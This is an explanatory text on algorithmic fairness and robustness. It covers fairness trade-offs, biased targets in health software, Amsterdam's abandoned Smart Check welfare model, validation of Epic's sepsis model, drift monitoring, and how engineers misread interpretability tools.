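Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains the conflict with one equation. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who really do reoffend (or fail to repay). Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

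Two hypothetical groups each contain 2,000 people. In both, 80 per cent of the people the software flags go on to reoffend, and the software misses 30 per cent of reoffenders.

| | Group A, p = 0.5 | Group B, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

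Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

Engineers could instead aim for a false positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups, with the software still missing 30 per cent of reoffenders. Then 88 per cent of flags in group A would be right but only 64 per cent in group B, so a judge ought to trust a flag less when the defendant belongs to group B. Alternatively, engineers could keep the PPV at 80 per cent and lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4 per cent, but the software would miss 83 per cent of the reoffenders in group A.

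When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, the PPV and both error rates can't all be equal across groups. Somebody has to choose which of these measures matters most and defend the choice. The consequences of a flag are a sensible place to start. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, the people wrongly flagged are harmed, but if it leads to extra medical care, the people the software misses are worse off.

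Fairness may still be possible. The unavoidable gap in false positive rates may be small. If the base rates in the example were 20 and 22 per cent, the false positive rates would be 4.4 and 4.9 per cent. Better information can also reduce every kind of error in both groups. Some of the conflict may come from the records, because the equation takes the base rate as given, but courts usually know only who was arrested again, which depends partly on where the police were looking.

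### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Fairness measures compare a model's output with a recorded outcome, so engineers can't use them to find out that they chose the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a large-scale example of this problem. American health systems used commercial software to select patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

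The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, and its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease than White patients with the same score.

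The fault lay in the target, the outcome that engineers fit a model to predict. This model predicted how much a patient would cost, and did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An engineer who checked whether the score meant the same cost in each group would have found little wrong. However, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

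To test this explanation, the researchers fitted three new models the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
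| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, even though all three targets sound reasonable and each model predicted the other two outcomes fairly well.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then kept the same inputs and fitting method but tried a target that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

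The new target isn't perfect either, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. Blood tests help as a separate check, but only for patients who have had them.

The researchers found the fault because they had the model's inputs, its outputs and, unusually, its target. An explanation of one patient's score would probably have listed past bills and diagnoses. Even if it accurately described how the model produced the score, it might not have prompted anyone to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

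### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Banks and governments often remove race, sex or nationality from a model's inputs to try to make it fair. The health software was biased even though it had no information about race. Even when a model is trained to predict the right thing, removing these inputs may achieve little, because other inputs, which engineers call proxies, can carry the same information.

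Suppose a bank fits a model to the past decisions of loan officers who often refused women. In the records, 600 of the 1,000 women have worked part-time, compared with 100 of the 1,000 men. If the bank removes sex from the data, the model can still match the old refusals fairly well by lowering the score of anyone who has worked part-time, which penalises six times as many women as men. If the bank removes part-time work too, the model may use career breaks instead, much as the pneumonia model could use wheezing in place of asthma.

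*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates automatic decision systems, describes how Rotterdam's welfare software ranked benefit recipients partly on their fluency in Dutch. An official who never saw a recipient's birthplace would still have seen an obvious proxy for it.

Engineers can look for less obvious proxies by training a second model to predict a person's sex or nationality from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are accurate, those inputs still contain most of the deleted information. That doesn't prove that the main model uses the information, so engineers also need to compare the main model's results for each group. They shouldn't remove every input that differs between groups, because some are relevant to the decision. Income, for example, often differs between men and women, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan.

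Deleting sex from a model's inputs can even introduce a bias. If women repay more often than men with the same income and debts, a model that can't tell them apart will overestimate women's risk. If the bank also erases sex from its records, its engineers can no longer calculate any of the fairness measures that compare men and women.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about most of these problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The software was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

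Investigators may ask applicants for bank statements, summon them to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and an investigation can delay money they need. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one that exposed the asthma pattern. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations. These records were a weakness because they reflected whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. The city also admitted that deciding whether an application had been worth investigating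 was partly subjective, so the outcome the model was trained to predict was uncertain.

City staff presented the plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-person committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and some other inputs. But the council still objected to the project as a whole, and in March 2022 it called on the city to stop it. It considered the software disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

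When fraud is rare, most of the applicants that software flags may be honest. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and the software catches 70 per cent of fraud but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest applicants. It therefore flags 21 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so more than four in five flags are wrong. Smart Check's flags would be right more often than this because it looked for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud.

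Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
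| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. In the last row the gap is reversed, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city had decided to judge the model by the second row because it believed people of every background should carry an equal burden of needless investigation. But by this measure, a group in which nearly everyone had made an error would score well even if the software flagged all of them, because only the few who had made no error could be flagged wrongly.

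On the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such software. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

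To correct the model, the engineers changed how much weight each past case had when they fitted it. Among cases worth investigating, they gave people with non-Western nationalities less weight and people with Western nationalities more. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a serious error, and so also between such errors and any input that acted as a proxy for nationality. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

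The correction also substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls the first effect mathematically guaranteed, but that doesn't follow from Chouldechova's equation. The equation rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but a model that is far from equal on several of them may still become more equal on all of them at the same time.

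Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that a model that treats migrants fairly overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Engineers can test such subgroups, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of subgroups and leaves fewer people in each. Two sexes, two nationality groups, three age bands and ten districts make 120 combinations.

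### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers used to, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

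The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases used to fit it had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't claim to know the cause.

Some of the gap between men and women could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the men and 120 of the women, which is 22 per cent more. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine. If the model wrongly flagged many more people, a 22 per cent gap would be much less likely to occur by chance.

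In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He said later that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

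Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though the city's own analysis had found that they were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept, since many of the objections to the model also apply to the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, and says the council has always said so. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to focus on the cost of living and how much paperwork recipients face.

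More safeguards might not have persuaded people like her to trust such software. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust only slightly.

### What a readable model could not settle

Choosing an interpretable model did help. The city could publish the model's 15 inputs, the Participation Council could object to particular ones, and the journalists could calculate the model's score for an imaginary applicant. Outsiders could also check that the calculation contained no term for nationality.

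The model had no term for nationality, so it had no curve that could show the bias against foreigners. The city found the bias by counting the wrong flags in each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model. To do this, it needed to know applicants' nationality and have investigators check whether the flags were right. The curves might have helped engineers work out which inputs were responsible for the bias, but they couldn't show whether the model would behave the same way with next year's applicants.

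The remaining disagreements were mostly about values, such as whether to equalise wrong flags among all applicants or only among honest ones, and whether a city should score poor people for suspicion at all. A graph can't resolve these questions. City councillor Elisabeth IJmker complained that the many protocols obscured such political questions. Councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

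The city's own description of the model shows why an open system still needs outside checks. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Dutch government's public list, marks Smart Check as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists among its advantages that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, although the pilot supported neither claim.

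### Fair advice and unfair decisions

Smart Check only gave advice, and a city employee always made the final decision. When a person has the final say, engineers can test the software thoroughly and still not know whether the decisions are fair. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 20 out of every 100 applicants in each of two groups. The loan officer overrules 10 of the 20 refusals in the first group, because she finds those applicants' stories convincing, but only two of the 20 in the second. She therefore refuses 10 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second, although the software's advice had equal selection rates.

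In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial, and showed some of them a risk model's estimates. People who saw the estimates still predicted less accurately than the model alone. Seeing them also tended to raise people's own risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The participants weren't judges, so the study is better evidence that a model's estimates can have this effect than of how often they do in court.

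In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for an experiment. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is the full report, and their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design and main results.

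About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that had sex and nationality among its inputs and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI without those two inputs. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

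| Who decided | Men and women | Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| With the fair AI | No clear preference | Nationality bias remained |
| With the generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

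The evidence on selective reliance is mixed. Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and their choices reflected those preferences as much with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own biases. They had also worried that the fair AI would strengthen those biases, but in their data it didn't. So the fair AI changed the average decision about men and women, but each person's prejudices influenced their choices about as much as before.

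The researchers made the "fair" AI by deleting sex and nationality from its inputs, after they couldn't get satisfactory results for both at the same time with a toolkit for reducing bias. They told the professionals that relying on the AI would ensure they did not discriminate. Deleting the two inputs can't guarantee that, because income remained an input and could have acted as a proxy for sex.

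In the health programme, doctors could correct for the biased score, because the hospital sent them information on many patients and let them decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 per cent were Black. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected very little of the bias that a better prediction target could have removed.

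An organisation that relies on human oversight should therefore apply its fairness measures to the final decisions as well as to the software's output. It should also compare across groups how often staff overrule the software and how often they are right to do so. In follow-up interviews, some professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also said they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, so training individuals may achieve little if the employer's policy is the problem.

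Software might also correct a person's bias. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, propose using a short list of readable rules to decide the cases where a decision-maker tends to be biased, while she decides the rest. They tested this only on simulated decision-makers. In one example, the task was to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year, and the simulated decision-maker's rate of recognising high earners was 18 percentage points higher for one sex than for the other. The rules cut that gap to 4 points and raised the error rate only from 16 to 17 per cent.

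One of those rules predicts a high income for people with enough education whose family relationship is "wife". The rule reduces the bias against women by using an obvious proxy for being a woman. The rule is written in plain words, so a bank's managers and lawyers could see this. They would then have to decide whether reducing the bias justifies treating married women differently.

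## How do engineers check whether a system still works when conditions change?

A system is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs, the people it is used on or its surroundings change. Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair in internal tests but showed a new bias in the pilot.

Engineers call a difference between the data behind a model and the cases it now meets a distribution shift. If x stands for the inputs of a case and y for its outcome, the pattern in the data has two parts:

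P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common each kind of case is, and P(y | x) is how often the outcome occurs in cases of that kind. Either can change without the other, and people can also change x on purpose.

- The mix of cases changes. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 75 per cent of self-employed ones. If the self-employed go from a tenth of all applicants to half, the model's accuracy falls from 93 to 85 per cent, although it is as good as ever on each group.
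- The link between inputs and outcome changes. If interest rates double, borrowers with the same income and debts as last year's will miss more payments.
- Someone alters the inputs to obtain a decision. An applicant who hears that the software looks at bank balances may borrow €5,000 from her brother for a week. Her score improves, but she is no more likely to repay.

Images can be altered too. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a harmless mole, and a model then classified it as malignant. They worried about fraud because payments for treatment can depend on what an image shows. A bank's engineers can test for similar tricks by listing the inputs an applicant could easily change, changing them in old cases, and counting how many refusals become approvals.

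### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software for American hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

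In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the data Epic used to develop it. They used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital's software raised an alert when the model's score was 6 or more. The paper's published counts cover true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the same four categories engineers use to compare groups.

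| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Of the patients with alerts, 12 per cent had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. In most of the cases the model caught, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. It caught 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

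The new hospital accounted for only part of the difference, because the two analyses also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

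According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A low threshold could explain some of the alerts, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases.

### Choosing a test by looking at the inputs

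The first version of the model had antibiotics among its inputs. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had recognised the problem. An engineer who knows this knows to test how good the scores were before anyone acted.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time ignoring its output after a certain moment. In the last evaluation, they ignored output after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness.

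| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last row, the Epic model was no better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that a patient's record is shorter before treatment, and any model does worse with less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the shorter record may account for more than half of the Epic model's fall, and the model's reliance on what doctors had already done may account for much of the rest.

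Engineers can use the same knowledge to test how the system would work at a hospital that records an input differently. Suppose antibiotics strongly affect the score, and pharmacists at a second hospital enter each order two hours late. Engineers can take old cases, delay every order by two hours, and count how many alerts come too late. Changes in diagnosis codes need a similar test. In October 2015, American hospitals replaced a set of about 14,000 codes with one of about 70,000. A model that looked for an old code would have stopped finding it, even in patients with the same illness.

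### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with boosted trees. It also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Epic said that this definition didn't exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can also adjust the new version using data from their own past patients before they switch it on.

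Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
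|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the second at every site. Even with the second version, at best about one in four flagged patients had sepsis. A threshold that suits one hospital may also be useless at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40 per cent of its sepsis cases.

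Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, the model flagged about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases at this threshold instead of 60 per cent. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 on the second.

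### Another place, another year, another group

Testing a model at another site or on data from a later period can show that it depends on local habits, as it did for the first Epic model, but may not show which ones. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a research letter that compared nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. A good result at a hospital with few cancer patients is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at a cancer centre. Two sites can also share a shortcut, as the X-ray collections did, so testing at the second site may not reveal it.

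To test a system on a later period, engineers hold back the most recent year of records instead of a random fifth. This catches only changes that have already happened, so they have to repeat the test as conditions change.

Results by subgroup matter for fairness and also help explain changes in the overall score. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General's health system without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department, and 0.75 among those admitted from there. More than two-thirds of patients went home, and many of them were presumably easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. A hospital that took only the sicker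 patients would get a much lower AUC from the same model.

Small subgroups give unreliable results. Among 1,397 women admitted through the maternity service, the AUC was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another, but each figure depends on a single patient. Engineers also can't examine a group that the records don't identify, such as the self-employed borrowers with guarantors.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test on the new version. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC didn't fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test. The new version appears to depend much less on doctors' orders than the old one, though it may still depend on them somewhat.

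### Changing details that should not matter

In a perturbation test, engineers change a detail that should not affect the output and check whether it does. Swapping the side markers on X-rays was one such test. Engineers need to run many more of these tests on language models, because a case written in ordinary prose contains many details that are irrelevant to the decision.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. One version had no social description, and the others gave the patient a label such as "Black", "homeless" or "high income". Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often for patients labeled "high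 income". They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

Some differences of this kind are reasonable, and a doctor has to judge which. A homeless patient, for example, may need a hospital bed for an injury that someone else could nurse at home. A change caused by typing errors is harder to justify. *The Medium is the Message* (2025), by Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues, tested four language models, including GPT-4, on patients' messages. The researchers added typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic wording to the messages, or changed or removed signs of the patient's sex. Across these changes, the models advised patients to look after themselves at home about 7 to 9 per cent more often.

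*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians with four language models on 800 versions of clinical cases, with three human experts reading each version. The models changed their treatment advice more than the clinicians did when the patient's sex or style of writing changed. The clinicians changed theirs more when a language model had rewritten the case as a summary or a conversation. The clinicians' changes may have been sensible, because rewriting can hide or play down clinical information.

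Somebody else's opinion can also sway a model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when the question included an outside opinion in assertive language. If a doctor types "this is clearly pneumonia" before asking for a second opinion, the model may therefore repeat her view. That would make its mistakes less independent of hers.

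Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these studies, so the figures are a poor guide to a system on sale now. The tests are easy to repeat, but engineers need to allow for a language model giving different answers to the same question. If 5 per cent of answers change when the same cases are simply run again, most of a 7 per cent change after adding typing errors is noise. A model can also pass all of these tests without being accurate, for example by telling every patient to stay at home.

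### Alarms for drift

The checks so far happen at a particular time, but engineers can also monitor a system in use for drift, a gradual or sudden change in its inputs or performance. The simplest alarm tracks a weekly count, such as the number of patients flagged by a hospital's software. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a week and the software normally flags 18 per cent of them. If nothing has changed, the weekly figure should fall outside the range of about 14.4 to 21.6 per cent in only three weeks in a thousand. A figure outside that range is therefore a reason to investigate.

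Such an alarm is quick because nobody has to wait for outcomes, but it can't show whether the model has become worse. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Epic's sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients may have been sicker. The alerts could have been as accurate as before and still have overwhelmed the staff. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a model whose patients changed considerably during the pandemic without a significant effect on its performance.

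Engineers who only count inputs and scores will also miss a change in how inputs relate to the outcome. After a rise in interest rates, the bank's applicants and their scores might look the same as last year's, while more applicants fail to repay. To notice this, engineers have to compare predictions with outcomes, which a bank may not have for years. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

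Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that regulators in the United States and Europe stress the importance of monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to do it routinely.

### When acting on a prediction hides the answer

Comparing predictions with outcomes becomes harder once people act on the predictions. Suppose software flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 40 of those would develop sepsis without extra treatment. The alerts prompt doctors to treat the flagged patients early, which prevents 20 cases. Another 20 patients develop sepsis among the 900 the software didn't flag.

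| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sepsis cases that had an alert | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 |

When software has prevented a third of all cases, the records can make it look half as precise as it is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call this the problem of confounding medical interventions. The better a model is at preventing harm, the worse it appears, so a hospital might switch off software that works. In one of their simulations, the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, and the measured share of correct alerts was then off by about 65 per cent of its true value, though the model hadn't changed.

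They propose a correction:

true PPV = recorded PPV − C / P(alert)

C is the change in the overall rate of sepsis that the software caused. In the example, the rate fell from 6 to 4 per cent, so C is −0.02. The software issued alerts for a tenth of the patients, so the true PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.1, or 0.40. Engineers can't observe C directly, so they estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it, which requires assumptions that the data can't confirm. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's score changes every 15 minutes.

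Acting on alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, and an alert may prompt the clinician to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their 2026 study, but they found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

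If engineers refit a model to records from after its launch, it can learn from its own effects. Patients it used to flag will look safe because doctors treated them early, much as asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records. A bank's records have a more permanent gap because the applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay.

The most dependable remedy is to handle some cases without acting on the model's output. A hospital can run a model before launch without showing doctors its alerts, as Dutta and colleagues did, but that gives a measurement unaffected by the alerts only for that period. To keep measuring, it could withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger those patients once doctors have come to rely on the alerts. A bank could instead approve a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse. It would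 lose money on some of those loans, and some of the borrowers would have debts they couldn't repay.

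## Can engineers trust the tools that explain models?

Engineers rarely read a model's calculations directly. They run software that produces a graph, a heatmap or a list of important inputs, and draw conclusions about the model from the output. Those conclusions can be wrong because the engineers misread the output or because it doesn't describe the model faithfully.

### Data scientists who misread the graphs

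Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched data scientists use two popular tools. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six of these problems into an exercise. The exercise used data from the 1994 American census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company received the data, a model, a short tutorial and one of the tools. Six had an additive model, which has a separate curve for each input. The other five had an opaque model and SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values.

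| Problem built into the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not suit people today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced by 38, the average | 4 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 |
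| The federal government appeared as an employer under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it. Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike at 38, as visible as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

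The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real graphs. The others saw graphs with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. People who saw the rearranged graphs had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready.

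Only 5.6 per cent of participants accurately described what the score on the graph of a single prediction meant, and only 1.9 per cent did so for the other two kinds of graph. About half didn't understand the graphs at all.

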